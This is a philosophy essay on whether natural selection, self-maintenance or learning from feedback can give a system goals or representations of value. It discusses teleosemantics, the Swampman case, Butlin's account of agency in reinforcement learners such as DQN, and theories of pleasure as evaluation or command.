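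This seems right for the frog. Benefit to its ancestors explains why the frog has its visual mechanism, but it also explains why the frog has a heart, and a heart does not represent anything as good. If past benefit were enough to make a state about goodness, every representation that natural selection has favoured would be about goodness. The monkeys' calls for eagles, snakes and leopards would all share this content, which would not help a monkey tell one predator from another.

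The benefit of a state can even conflict with its truth. Tyler Burge and others object to teleosemantics on the grounds that evolution selects for practical success, not truth. Papineau's hardest example is the claim that most psychologically healthy people overestimate their social standing. If natural selection has favoured this error because it makes people more enterprising, then the belief that one is popular does good *because* it is false. Papineau replies that the belief has two functions, raising confidence and guiding action, and that only guiding action matters for content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because they think they are popular needs that belief to be true. If this reply works, the boost to confidence is a benefit of the belief but not part of its content.

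One objection to Millikan's theory is that it makes the frog's state mean something like "good for the frog" after all. Ancestral frogs did not benefit from snapping at an infected fly, or at a healthy one when a crow was nearby. So perhaps the content should be "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". If we add every such condition, we end up with something like "a thing the frog would benefit from snapping at". Millikan can resist this, because a Normal condition has to belong to a minimal and general explanation of past success, and an explanation of how frogs feed themselves can leave out crows. Her rule about variation also counts against this content, because the frog's state varies with the direction of the prey, but nothing in the example makes it vary with how much good the prey would do.

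The candidate contents disagree about which snaps are mistakes:

| What the state represents | A snap at a speck of dirt | A snap at an infected fly |
|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | Correct | Correct |
| Fly (Papineau) | Mistaken | Correct |
| Food (Millikan) | Mistaken | Correct if the fly still nourishes the frog |
| Something good for the frog | Mistaken | Mistaken |

A different animal might have a state with the content in the last row. Suppose food, water, warmth and shelter can all produce this state, which is stronger the more the thing would benefit the animal in its present condition, and another mechanism compares these strengths to choose what the animal will pursue. Such choices succeeded in the past because the strength of the state matched the benefit on offer. The presence of food cannot explain their success, because sometimes the animal did better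 by leaving the food and going to drink. Under both Millikan's rule and Papineau's recipe, the state would then represent how good each option was for the animal. The animal could be wrong about an option's value even when it correctly perceived what was in front of it.

That state would be a value variable, and its content would come from how the animal used it. The frog seems to have nothing like it. Papineau cites physiological research suggesting that separate channels of visual information guide the frog's prey-catching, obstacle avoidance and escape from looming threats, and that damage to the visual system can impair some of these abilities and spare others. A frog has no integrated system for making decisions, so it cannot weigh a fly against a threat. For the frog, then, "good for me" describes only why the mechanism evolved.

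Neander's theory would make it harder for a state to be about what is good, because the state would have to respond to the benefit itself. Sugar and warmth affect an animal's senses, but it is much less clear that their benefit to the animal does. But she applies this condition only to sensory states, so a value variable further from the senses might still be about what is good.

Even an animal that met all these conditions would represent goodness only in a thin sense. The relevant benefit is a contribution to inclusive fitness, which can conflict with the animal's own welfare. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its hive usually dies, so selection favoured stinging because it helped the bee's relatives. In that case, "good for me" does not correctly describe why the mechanism evolved. The animal also need not be able to make value judgements, because teleosemantic theories explain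 what a state refers to, not how its owner understands it.

### A copy with no history

If content depends on history, a creature without a history cannot represent anything. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks, talks and pulls his hand away from flames just as Davidson would. But Swampman has no ancestors, so his organs have no selected functions, and on teleosemantic theories his brain states have no content.

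Millikan accepts this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and Neander offer a theory of what representation is, not of how people ordinarily recognise it, and they compare it with the theory that water is H2O. A liquid could look and taste exactly like water, but it would not be water if it were not made of H2O. Likewise, Swampman's states could resemble beliefs in every observable way without being beliefs.

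Papineau used to agree, but his later reply is more cautious. He grants that Swampman, if he existed, would represent things in the everyday sense. Teleosemantics would then be false, because not all representing creatures would have a history of selection. But Swampman does not exist, and actual creatures with representations do have such a history, because mechanisms so complex and useful do not arise by chance. Critics may still ask why the history should be part of what representation *is*, and not just its cause. Papineau answers that we could also define a watch as any portable thing that shows the time, designed or not, but we would gain nothing by doing so. Every actual watch has a designer, and to understand how one works we have to ask what its parts are meant to do.

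This is a good reason to study the history of anything that represents, but a weaker reason to say that representation consists in that history. Papineau himself describes his point about understanding as heuristic rather than a matter of principle.

Swampman is even more of a problem where value is concerned. Leaving his hand on a hot stove or going a week without water seems bad for him, whatever we decide about his thoughts. Fred Dretske tried to weaken such intuitions with a story about a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car. The copy's fuel gauge does not move with the level in its tank. Dretske says the gauge isn't failing to do anything, even though we may want to call it broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. That is persuasive about the gauge, but the car is no worse off for having a gauge that doesn't work, whereas Swampman dies if his heart stops.

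### Norms for things that must keep themselves going

Some philosophers think that norms come from what a system must do now to keep existing. In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard object that theories of selected functions mainly explain how parts came to be present in organisms, and treat the organisation of the whole organism as a derivative issue.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) explain the heart's function without mentioning ancestors. On their account, pumping is the heart's function because the rest of the body, including the liver, lungs and veins, can maintain itself only if the heart pumps. The heart depends on those organs in turn. The body also needs the heart to pump at a certain rate, so the account gives a standard for how fast the heart should beat as well as whether it should beat.

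The same idea could explain why anything matters to a system. A rock lasts without doing anything, but a living cell lasts only while it takes in energy and uses it to rebuild its parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Sugar therefore affects whether the cell continues to exist, regardless of any observer. A thermostat has no comparable stake in its own success. If the room stays at 14 degrees all winter, the people in it suffer but the thermostat is undamaged.

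*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) uses this idea to define an agent. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be a source of activity in them, and regulate this activity according to norms. It need not supply all the energy for what it does, as when a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. But it must adapt its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that helps to sustain it. A whirlpool also lasts only while energy flows through it, but it does not adapt in this way.

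Robots usually don't meet this definition because an observer or designer decides what counts as part of the robot and what counts as success. The observer must also be an individual, and if it took another observer to make them one, the explanation would never end. The explanation can end with a cell because a cell's own activity makes it an individual.

Burge's account of *primitive agency*, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), also starts with the whole organism. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, swims by beating its cilia in coordination. Burge counts this as something the paramecium does, not just something that happens inside it. He thinks such activity can succeed or fail by the organism's own standards, even though a paramecium represents nothing. In his view, representation begins with perception, and biological usefulness cannot explain what makes a perception accurate.

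Self-maintenance accounts apply to Swampman from his first minute because they don't require him to have a history. His liver and lungs already depend on his heart, so his heart has the function of pumping. Burns and thirst are bad for him because they threaten the organisation that keeps him alive.

However, a creature can have a good of its own without representing it. If Burge is right, food is good for a paramecium even though the paramecium has no state about food, let alone about goodness. Barandiaran and Rama offer an account of error, but not of error about value. They point out that if a goal were simply the state in which a system ends up, the ultimate goal of every living thing would be death. They instead place goals in a network of means and ends, whose highest end is maintaining the creature's whole pattern of behaviour.

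Their main example is a mistake babies make before they are about a year old. An adult hides a toy several times in place A, where the baby finds it, and then hides it in place B while the baby watches. A few seconds later, the baby reaches for A again. The error is a failure to coordinate the habit of reaching for A with the memory of the toy at B. But this error is about how to get the toy. The example doesn't require the baby to represent the toy as good, or explain how the baby could be wrong to want it.

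### Do only living things have a good of their own?

Even if things can matter only to systems that must keep themselves going, some of those systems might not be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly do not restrict agency to living organisms, and Tomczyk observes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their three conditions for agency do not mention being alive. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that engineers could design a standard AI system to be minimally autopoietic, meaning that it would maintain and construct itself.

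The talk *Desire homuncularism* proposes a more demanding condition, developed from a suggestion Daniel Dennett made late in his career, drawing on Terrence Deacon, that a genuine mind must have parts which themselves care about something in a simpler way. A corporation that replaces an employee goes on pursuing profit, whereas a volunteer club's goals shift when it gains or loses a member, because they arise from what the members want. It is also harder to fake the satisfaction of such goals. Someone could seem to satisfy a corporation's goal by altering a spreadsheet, but would have to deceive the club's members one by one. By this standard AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does not really care about winning, and language models may be no different. But the condition concerns how a system is organised, so a machine could in principle meet it.

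In his 2026 talk on reinforcement learning, Butlin argues that a system might not need to maintain itself to have experiences that feel good or bad. He is responding to the claim that AI systems cannot have such experiences because only living, self-maintaining systems have the necessary interests. He points out that animals have pleasant and unpleasant experiences connected with external events such as reproduction. A non-living system could copy the internal processes behind those experiences. He argues that such a system could have the experiences too, because conscious experience depends on a system's internal features.

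Reproduction is a good example, because mating often uses up an animal's energy and puts it in danger, and does nothing to keep it alive. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that mating matters to an animal as part of its way of life, since they hold that a web of habits can maintain itself much as a body does. They also compare a single self-reinforcing habit to a parasite, which suggests that copying one process would not produce a subject to whom anything mattered. But this reply no longer ties value to staying alive, and it leaves open whether a machine could have its own web of habits.

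Butlin's premise about internal features also conflicts with some versions of teleosemantics. If experience depends only on what is inside a system now, Swampman can feel pain from the start. It will then seem to him that something is wrong, which looks like a representation without a history. Dretske avoided this conclusion by holding that experience depends on content, and therefore on history, which implies that Swampman feels nothing. Anyone who finds that incredible has a reason to take Butlin's argument seriously. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, so a machine that felt pain would have a good of its own, even if it had not evolved and did not need to do anything to survive.

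## Does learning from feedback give a system goals, or only working parts?

Natural selection takes many generations to give a part its function, but a bird can learn to eat red pellets in an afternoon, even if none of its ancestors ever encountered one. If the visual state that now triggers its pecking has a function, that function must come at least partly from the bird's own past. Learning might also give the bird a *goal*, an outcome by which the whole animal's behaviour counts as succeeding or failing.

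### Why Dretske required learning

When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the words she is singing may mean something, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Dretske worried that thoughts might be like this, with a brain state moving the body while its meaning made no difference. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he argued that learning is what makes meaning matter. As Butlin sets out the theory, a piece of behaviour is an action, governed by thought, if it meets three conditions:

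1. Internal states of some type correlate with a feature of the surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in a state of that type.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The bird meets all three. Its visual state already correlated with red pellets before their taste connected that state to pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would have brought grit as often as food, and the connection would probably not have formed. So the correlation partly explains why the state now causes pecking. Dretske concludes that the state has acquired the function of indicating red pellets, and that a bird in this state believes, in a modest sense, that red pellets are in front of it.

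Dretske also needed learning to explain error. Dennett (1988) discusses Dretske's example of a doorbell in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. When a short circuit rings the bell, the ringing does not indicate that anyone is pressing the button, although it is supposed to. But the people who installed the doorbell gave it that function. Dretske wanted a function that nobody had assigned, and he thought the bird's learning provided one.

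A thermostat fails the second condition. Its sensor controls the boiler only because engineers knew that the sensor varies with temperature and connected the two. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, also fails. Some state in the plant must track the season and cause the change, but evolution built in the connection. Dretske held that natural selection explains why such plants exist today, but not why the state inside a particular plant has the effect it has. In the bird, the correlation made a difference during the life of the animal whose behaviour we are explaining.

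### Dennett's objection

Dennett doesn't see why learning should be special in this way, since natural selection is also a process of trial and error. He argues that if an animal's dealings with its environment can give its "soft" wiring a definite function, the same kind of process can give "hard" wiring a function over the lifetime of the species.

Dennett's example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which looks around the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge, because they would hatch into rivals for its foster parents' attention. The chick has learned none of this and surely doesn't know why it does it, but the behaviour plainly has a point. Dretske was willing to say that no belief explains it. He told Dennett in a letter that he did not think there could be innate concepts or beliefs, because we use beliefs and desires to explain behaviour that an organism acquires during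 its life. Dennett agrees that there is a vast difference between the chick and a murderer who knows exactly what he is doing, but denies that a history of conditioning could account for it, since an animal does not learn from conditioning what its own states mean.

Jerry Fodor raised a different objection, which Dennett endorses. On Dretske's theory, a state gains its meaning while the animal is learning and can be mistaken only afterwards. Fodor questioned whether there is a clear point at which learning ends.

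Dennett also imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry the sleeping capsule. For four centuries the robot must find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots. Dretske replied that on its first day the robot's states would have only the functions its engineers had assigned, but that they could acquire functions of their own as the robot learned. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests a compromise in which engineers could pre-load a machine with states that would later become representations through its interaction with the world.

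Dennett's objection is strong if the question is whether evolution can give a state a function, since the heart has one without learning anything. It is weaker against the idea that learning makes behaviour belong to the individual. Butlin suggests that an agent may need some independence from the knowledge that went into its original design, though he admits that this does not fully justify the requirement. But in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) denies that any sharp line separates blind selection from intelligent design. Even engineers range from the brilliant to those who adopt whatever solution occurs to them. In his view, systems differ only in how flexibly they respond to reasons.

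### Functions that arise within a lifetime

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, treats natural selection and learning as separate ways for a system to acquire functions. Producing an outcome is a *stabilised function* of a system if doing so has systematically contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems, to the survival of the individual organism, or, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce that outcome. In Shea's account, a system has a *task function* if it produces an outcome robustly (roughly, from different starting points and despite disturbances) and producing that outcome is either a stabilised function or what someone designed the system to do.

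For example, a child claps, a parent smiles, and the child learns to clap at the right moments. The clapping now has the function of making the parent smile. Evolution may explain why smiles encourage children, but Shea can identify the function without that explanation. When several outcomes occur together, he chooses the one that directly helps to preserve the habit. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm helps only indirectly, so the function of reaching is to get the grape.

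The different sources of function can conflict. If a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates reward centres in its brain, the stimulation becomes a task function, even though it doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce and the rat may be better off eating. So a learned function can be unrelated to what is good for the learner.

Some learning does not depend on feedback in this way. A baby can learn to recognise a new face without any reward. Shea traces the function of that new ability to the evolutionary function of the mechanism that learns faces. This explanation works less well for simple association, because its evolutionary function is only to track something useful. An association acquires a more specific function when it guides behaviour that feedback preserves.

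Garson (2016) reaches a similar view in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* by extending the idea of selection. Suppose an animal can run, jump or pull a lever, and only pulling the lever brings food. It comes to pull the lever more often, and one correct explanation is that doing so brings food. Millikan thinks each pull is in some sense a copy of earlier pulls, which preserves the traditional idea that things with functions belong to lines of descent. Garson suspects that the animal just keeps one disposition in preference to others. He argues that this *differential retention* is enough for a function, because it explains why the disposition is there, separates its function from its accidental effects, and allows it to malfunction.

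He applies the same reasoning to synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain keeps some and loses others, depending partly on what they do, but synapses do not obviously reproduce. If retention is enough to give a synapse a function, the brain creates new functions throughout life.

If any effect that helps a thing persist counted as its function, too many things would have functions. For example, a leaking gas hose may go unrepaired because its fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but overcoming people is not the leak's function. To exclude such cases, Garson requires retention to occur within a population, which *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) defines as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Synapses that compete for space on the same cell meet this condition, but a solitary leak does not.

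It is less clear whether training a neural network counts as selection. *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not. Training usually involves calculating how to adjust each connection in a single network to reduce error, rather than trying out many networks and keeping the best. Shea's account is easier to apply here because it treats learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. Butlin builds on this account and accepts that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect.

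### An image classifier that pursues nothing

A heart has a function but no goals. Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions miss this difference, because AlexNet, an image classifier that Krizhevsky and colleagues presented in 2012, would meet them and so count as an agent.

AlexNet sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns each image a probability for every category. A learning procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's connections to make that label more likely next time. Eventually, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserves this arrangement because of that correlation. So AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything.

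AlexNet uses *supervised learning*, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input. Its outputs have no effect on which image comes next. DQN, the Atari player, receives feedback on how the score has changed, but not on which move would have been best, and its moves affect what appears on the screen next.

DQN's learning rule passes credit for later rewards back to the moves that led to them. DQN can therefore come to prefer a move that earns nothing at once over one that earns a few points, if the first move leads to larger rewards later. Butlin calls this *instrumental* behaviour. AlexNet could not learn this even if its labels affected the next picture, because its learning procedure doesn't factor in how a label affects later pictures.

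Butlin's *instrumental view* is that something is an agent if and only if it has come to match at least some of its outputs to its inputs through a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value when information about which inputs follow which outputs influences it, and it has the function of promoting a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

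The two conditions have to work together. On Butlin's view, an agent has learned to do what it does because doing it leads to better results later. A robot programmed to take the shortest route through a particular maze behaves instrumentally but has learned nothing. AlexNet has learned to classify images, which is not instrumental behaviour.

### Which learning systems are agents?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses between options that give random rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and has to discover which option gives the best rewards on average. Its choice does not change the situation it faces next, so Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents.

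Dretske's example of the red-pellet bird does not show the kind of learning that Butlin thinks agency requires. Each peck brings its reward at once, and the bird does not need to use one peck to set up another, so the task is closer to a bandit problem than to an Atari game. A real bird can still count as an agent, because it can presumably also learn that a short flight leads to a place with food.

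Planning systems fail to be agents in Butlin's sense for a different reason. A programmer gives such a system a model of its environment, and the system calculates the best policy. Its behaviour may be highly instrumental, but it has not learned anything.

A system need not represent the consequences of its actions to qualify as an agent. In Monte Carlo control, a program follows a fixed policy through many complete episodes and records the total reward that followed each action in each situation. It then changes the policy to favour the actions with higher average totals, and repeats the process. The program may have no record of which situation an action leads to, but those later situations affect the totals. They therefore influence what the program learns, and Butlin counts it as an agent.

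Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough and then use the fixed policy. Butlin says a system frozen in this way is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. It is not an agent before training, when its outputs are random, but becomes one gradually as learning explains more of what it does. This lets him answer Fodor's question about the whistle, since his theory does not require a sharp end to practice. He says language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training do not affect later inputs.

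### How a whole system gets a goal

Butlin uses the same history to explain the difference between functions and goals. Both can arise when an entity receives inputs from an environment, produces outputs that affect it, and gets feedback that preserves or changes the entity's features. If feedback preserves a feature because the feature has a certain effect, producing that effect is the feature's function. The pattern that responds to pandas in AlexNet can acquire a function this way.

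To have a goal, a system must learn how its outputs affect later inputs and rewards, and change in ways that tend to bring more reward over an episode. We can then explain an output by its contribution to the system's success over time. For example, DQN moves its paddle left because moving left in that situation tends to lead to more points later. The connections inside DQN have functions, but Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because only the whole system interacts with the environment through a sequence of outputs.

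Butlin's notion of a goal is deliberately limited. A system can have a goal without having it in mind, and even an animal acting from habit could have one, because the notion doesn't match the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit. He leaves it to further work to check whether the theory gives sensible results in biology, where most animals should qualify as agents but most populations and organs should not.

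The cuckoo chick is a difficult case for the theory. Rolling the other eggs out of the nest improves the chick's prospects, and the whole chick does the rolling. But the behaviour was produced by natural selection and the chick did not learn it, so on the instrumental view it is not an action. Dennett would again object that evolution has played the same role as learning. Butlin grants Dretske's learning requirement for the sake of argument, so he does not settle this dispute.

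### The mimic

DQN's policy pairs each screen with a move. Once we know that policy, we can use supervised learning to train another network to make the same moves. Butlin argues that this second network is not an agent, even if it plays exactly as DQN does.

During training, the later effects of a move helped to determine whether DQN would keep making it, whereas the mimic only had to match the answer sheet. If the sheet had listed disastrous moves, the mimic would have learned them just as readily. Instrumental value explains the mimic's moves only because it explains where the training data came from.

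This is a real difference in how the two systems came to behave as they do, but it is harder to show that only one of them *now* has a goal. Suppose engineers freeze both networks, so that neither can learn further, and the two respond identically to every possible screen. The mimic can then overcome any disturbance that DQN can. A dispositional theorist will say that if one of them is pursuing a high score, so is the other.

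Butlin argues that accounts based on immediate causes would have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But we can also distinguish them without looking at their history. DQN's moves change its next inputs, and it can reach a high score by many routes, whereas AlexNet labels one picture after another. This criterion groups the mimic with DQN. The contrast therefore supports the idea that goals involve interaction over time, but it does not show that they depend on history.

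If an engineer copied the frozen DQN onto a second computer, it would be odd for the copy to lack a goal that the original had. But copying is no more sensitive to instrumental value than the mimic's training was. If the copy inherits DQN's goal because its moves trace back to DQN's learning, we need to explain why the mimic doesn't inherit it too. Perhaps it is because the copy preserves the internal structure that DQN's learning shaped, while the mimic may produce the same moves by different means. But this explanation relies on the system's present structure as well as its history.

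Shea's account separates the mimic less sharply from the other player. He allows that behaviour people learn by imitation may have a function because of its history in their family or social group, and that a system can have task functions by design. If engineers build the mimic to achieve high scores and it does so robustly, then achieving high scores is one of its task functions, and it can fail at this. That leaves open whether achieving high scores is also the mimic's own goal. Butlin concludes that it is not, but his conclusion follows from his theory, so the case cannot independently support the theory. Anyone who finds the two frozen players equally goal-directed has some reason to reject the claim that goals require a particular history.

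### Can a system have a goal without representing value?

Even if Butlin is right about goals, a system with a goal may not represent anything as good. He says his paper is not about representations. He uses "instrumental value" to mean how much an output contributes to later reward. Learning can be sensitive to that contribution without producing any state that represents it.

Suppose a program learns by Monte Carlo control. When training ends, the engineers delete the averages it used to estimate the value of each action and keep only a list of which action to take in each situation. Those actions are on the list because they led to more reward, so the program still has a goal by Butlin's standard. But it no longer contains a value variable. It acts like someone who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning.

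Conversely, it seems possible for a system to have value variables without having a goal. A program that solves a bandit problem may keep a running average of the reward from each option and choose based on those averages. The averages are at least candidates for value variables. But on Butlin's view the program is not an agent and has no goal, because its choices do not affect the situations it will face next.

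A theory of goals can define what counts as success for a system without explaining how, or whether, the system represents success. When DQN loses a game, it fails to achieve its goal, which is different from wrongly representing the losing move as good.

### Looking ahead before acting

Some reinforcement learning systems do more than repeat what worked before; they use a model of the environment to search through possible futures. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that these systems can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

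R-Max, an algorithm Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, is an example of such a search. It keeps one table of the situations each action is likely to lead to and another of the reward to expect in each situation. Before acting, it adds up the expected rewards for every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead, then takes the first action in the sequence with the highest total. If the expected reward for one situation changes, R-Max's choices can change at the next calculation, without more trial and error.

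*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. On a strict reading, this would exclude DQN, which has no such model, but could include a planning system whose model came from a programmer. Butlin's instrumental view includes DQN and excludes the planning system, because it classifies systems by how they came to behave as they do, not by how they choose now.

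R-Max comes closer to having reasons in the ordinary sense than the program with only a list of actions, because it chooses by comparing possible outcomes. But a reason for an action usually counts in favour of it. R-Max turns left because its calculation gives left the highest total. The content of the states that guide its choice determines whether that total represents turning left as *better* or only controls what R-Max does.

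## Does a state that guides action evaluate, or only command?

The total that makes R-Max turn left might have evaluative content, such as "turning left is best", or directive content, such as "turn left". R-Max would move the same way in either case, so we can't tell from its movements which content the total has, if any.

Whether a state evaluates or only commands matters because only a state with evaluative content can be mistaken about value. If a state only directs an animal to drink, the animal fulfils that directive even when the water is poisoned.

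### Representations that face both ways

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) uses the call a hen makes when she finds food as a simple example of a representation that both describes and directs. The call's function is to bring her chicks to the food, so it has directive content, roughly "come here and eat". The chicks get fed only if there is food where the hen is calling, so the call also has descriptive content, roughly "there is food here". Millikan calls such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

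A pushmi-pullyu representation is simpler than a belief joined to a desire. The chick goes to where the hen calls, without having to form a belief about where the food is, recall that it wants to eat, and conclude that it should go there. To be of use to the chick, a purely descriptive state would have to be combined with a goal, and a purely directive state with information about the world, so both require a capacity for inference. Millikan suspects that beliefs and desires evolved later, as more specialised states.

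She thinks people have pushmi-pullyu representations too. An intention to see the dentist on Tuesday guides what a person does that day, and also describes the day so that the person can plan around it. A parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" both reports a custom and enforces it.

Combining description with direction does not make a pushmi-pullyu representation evaluative. The description "there is food here" does not mean that the food is good, and the directive "come here and eat" is neither true nor false. Millikan comes closer to evaluation when she discusses words like "rude" and "graceful", which seem to describe a thing and also recommend an attitude towards it. But she doubts that directive and descriptive content are enough to explain what it is to think something rude.

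### Does every representation give orders?

Millikan holds that some human beliefs are purely descriptive and some desires purely directive. Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that her theory leaves no room for either. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A representation stands between a producer and a consumer, and the consumer has the function of producing some effect.
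2. Some condition in the world explains how consumers succeeded in producing that effect in the past, so the representation describes that condition.
3. The representation is supposed to make the consumer produce the effect. If that is enough for directive content, the representation also directs the consumer to produce it.
4. Every representation therefore has both kinds of content, simply because of what a representation is.

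This is awkward for people who accept pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and command at once, because they hoped to explain how pure descriptions and pure commands developed from such states. If the argument works, the two could not have separated. Artiga leaves open whether to give up pushmi-pullyu representations or revise the theory.

Artiga uses an imaginary version of the beaver's tail slap to answer the obvious objection that many representations do not call for any particular response. On hearing the slap, some beavers hide, some run away, some defend the burrow, some look for the predator to attack it, and some stop to think. The slap can still mean "danger", because all these responses were useful only when there was danger. But that explanation works only if there is a definite set of responses whose past success counts. Artiga concludes that the slap is still supposed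 to bring something about, even if that is a long list of responses.

Millikan has replied that the argument misunderstands her theory and leaves out features of it that are incompatible with the conclusion. Her 1995 definition of a directive representation suggests one objection. She says that such a representation has the function of guiding its users to bring about what would satisfy it, as a blueprint guides builders to produce the house it shows. A representation can have useful effects without showing them as a blueprint does. One of her examples is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, which can help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. If this belief is directive at all, its instruction is something like "do whatever makes sense if there is an umbrella in the closet", which adds nothing to the description.

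Another reply is to keep pushmi-pullyu representations and reject any theory that conflicts with them. They help explain how simple organisms adapt their behaviour to their surroundings without inference, and this explanation does not depend on a particular theory of content. But the explanation also limits how widely the idea applies, because it suits chicks better than people, who can usually separate what they know from what they want. And a state that plays no part in inference may be only a borderline case of representation.

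If Artiga is right, a state that represents something as good must also direct some response. Showing that a state commands would then not rule out that it also evaluates.

### "Do this" and "doing this is good"

Butlin (2021) observes in *Directive Content* that philosophers have paid little attention to what makes a state an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of that action as having a certain value. He argues that the case for the liberal view of directive content, which may look like the natural default, is weaker than it first seems, and that there is much to be said for a stricter view.

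Ward also argues for a strict standard for what counts as a representation. The heart's contractions cause the blood to distribute oxygen, but it would be strange to say that they tell the blood to do so. Similarly, Ward regards the firing of a nerve cell in the spinal cord as a mere trigger for the muscle contraction that follows. In her view, a state that shapes behaviour is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours in different conditions. A state that always causes the same left turn fails this test, but one that gets an animal to water might pass if the animal can walk there, swim there or go round a fallen tree.

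This distinguishes instructions from triggers, but not from evaluations. An animal could go round the tree whether its state meant "get to the water" or "it would be good to be at the water". Philosophers have examined this difference in most detail in their debate about pleasure.

### Is pleasure a judgement or a demand?

A feeling's *valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Evaluativists think valence represents things as good or bad, while imperativists think it is a command for more or less of something.

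In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends evaluativism by arguing that valence tracks adaptive value and signs of it. Natural selection has made some things pleasant from the start, such as eating when hungry, and others unpleasant, such as being injured. Other things become pleasant or unpleasant because we associate them with these. Someone who wakes up vomiting after eating chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks.

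Carruthers then argues that this explains why valence has the role it does. When people choose between options, they often imagine each one and take whichever feels best. This works only because pleasant things tend to have adaptive value. Valence also drives learning. If an apple tastes better than expected, the brain raises its stored value for apples, which is useful only if the taste carries information about the value of apples. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever explains how its role became established, so Carruthers concludes that valence represents adaptive value.

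Valence also lets an animal compare things that have little else in common, such as food and shelter. If these comparisons work because valence matches how much each option would help the animal, valence resembles the value variable that the frog seemed to lack.

Carruthers accepts that this argument does not rule out a command as well. Valence could be a pushmi-pullyu representation with the content "this is good, so get more of it". But he thinks that if valence represents value, we can explain its part in choice and learning without a command. Imperativists therefore have to show why we need one.

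### The saint, the dentist and the accident

Some imperativists think the command is about the feeling itself. Barlassina (2020) argues in *Beyond good and bad* that a pleasant experience has the content "Get more of me!" and an unpleasant one "Get less of me!" He supports this with cases where a feeling's valence seems not to match its evaluation of the world.

In one case, a general and a saint have saved a village from bandits, and both feel proud as the villagers celebrate them. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint finds hers unpleasant because she thinks a servant of God should be humble. Yet both feelings represent their owners' actions as good. In another case, a man looks in the mirror after a bad dentist has wrecked his mouth. It looks terrible to him, but he is so full of anaesthetic that the sight is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. And someone might wake up miserable without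 being miserable *about* anything.

Carruthers answers that people can evaluate several things at once. The saint sees her actions as good and her pride as bad. The man in the mirror recognises damage, or judges that it is bad, without having the non-conceptual evaluation that would make the sight unpleasant. A depressed person may find that nothing seems good and that this itself seems bad. Barlassina argues that if the saint evaluated her actions as good and her pride as bad, she should have mixed feelings, but she feels no pleasure at all.

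Carruthers' own counterexample is that people often cannot help looking at a gruesome accident. If the unpleasantness of the sight were a command to have less of that experience, we would expect them to look away. Their attention is easier to explain if the unpleasantness represents the accident as bad, because bad things are worth knowing about. An imperativist could reply that curiosity overrides the command, but Carruthers argues that the unpleasantness itself seems to attract attention.

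Other imperativists think the command is about the world. Fear of a bear would then mean something like "less of this bear!" Carruthers objects that fear already includes an urge to run or freeze. The brain produces this urge directly when it registers the danger, and produces the unpleasant feeling separately. So a command to get away from the bear seems to explain the urge but not the unpleasantness.

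Cases like these cannot easily settle the question, because each side can redescribe the other's examples. Settling it requires a way to tell a command from an evaluation without assuming either theory of pleasure.

### Two guides to what a state says

Martínez and Barlassina (2026) propose two such guides in *The informational profile of valence*. Both treat a mental state as a signal passing from the senses to behaviour.

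Under the *Informational Asymmetry Principle*, a state is descriptive if it carries more information about the world than about what the animal will do, directive if it carries more about behaviour, and a pushmi-pullyu representation if it carries equal amounts about both. Seeing a tree is descriptive because it carries a lot of information about what is there but little about what the person will do next. A motor program for moving a hand is directive, since most of its information is about the movement and little is about the surroundings.

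Under the *Processing Stage Principle*, a state is descriptive if it is closer to the intake of sensory information, directive if it is closer to the production of behaviour, and a pushmi-pullyu representation if it lies in between.

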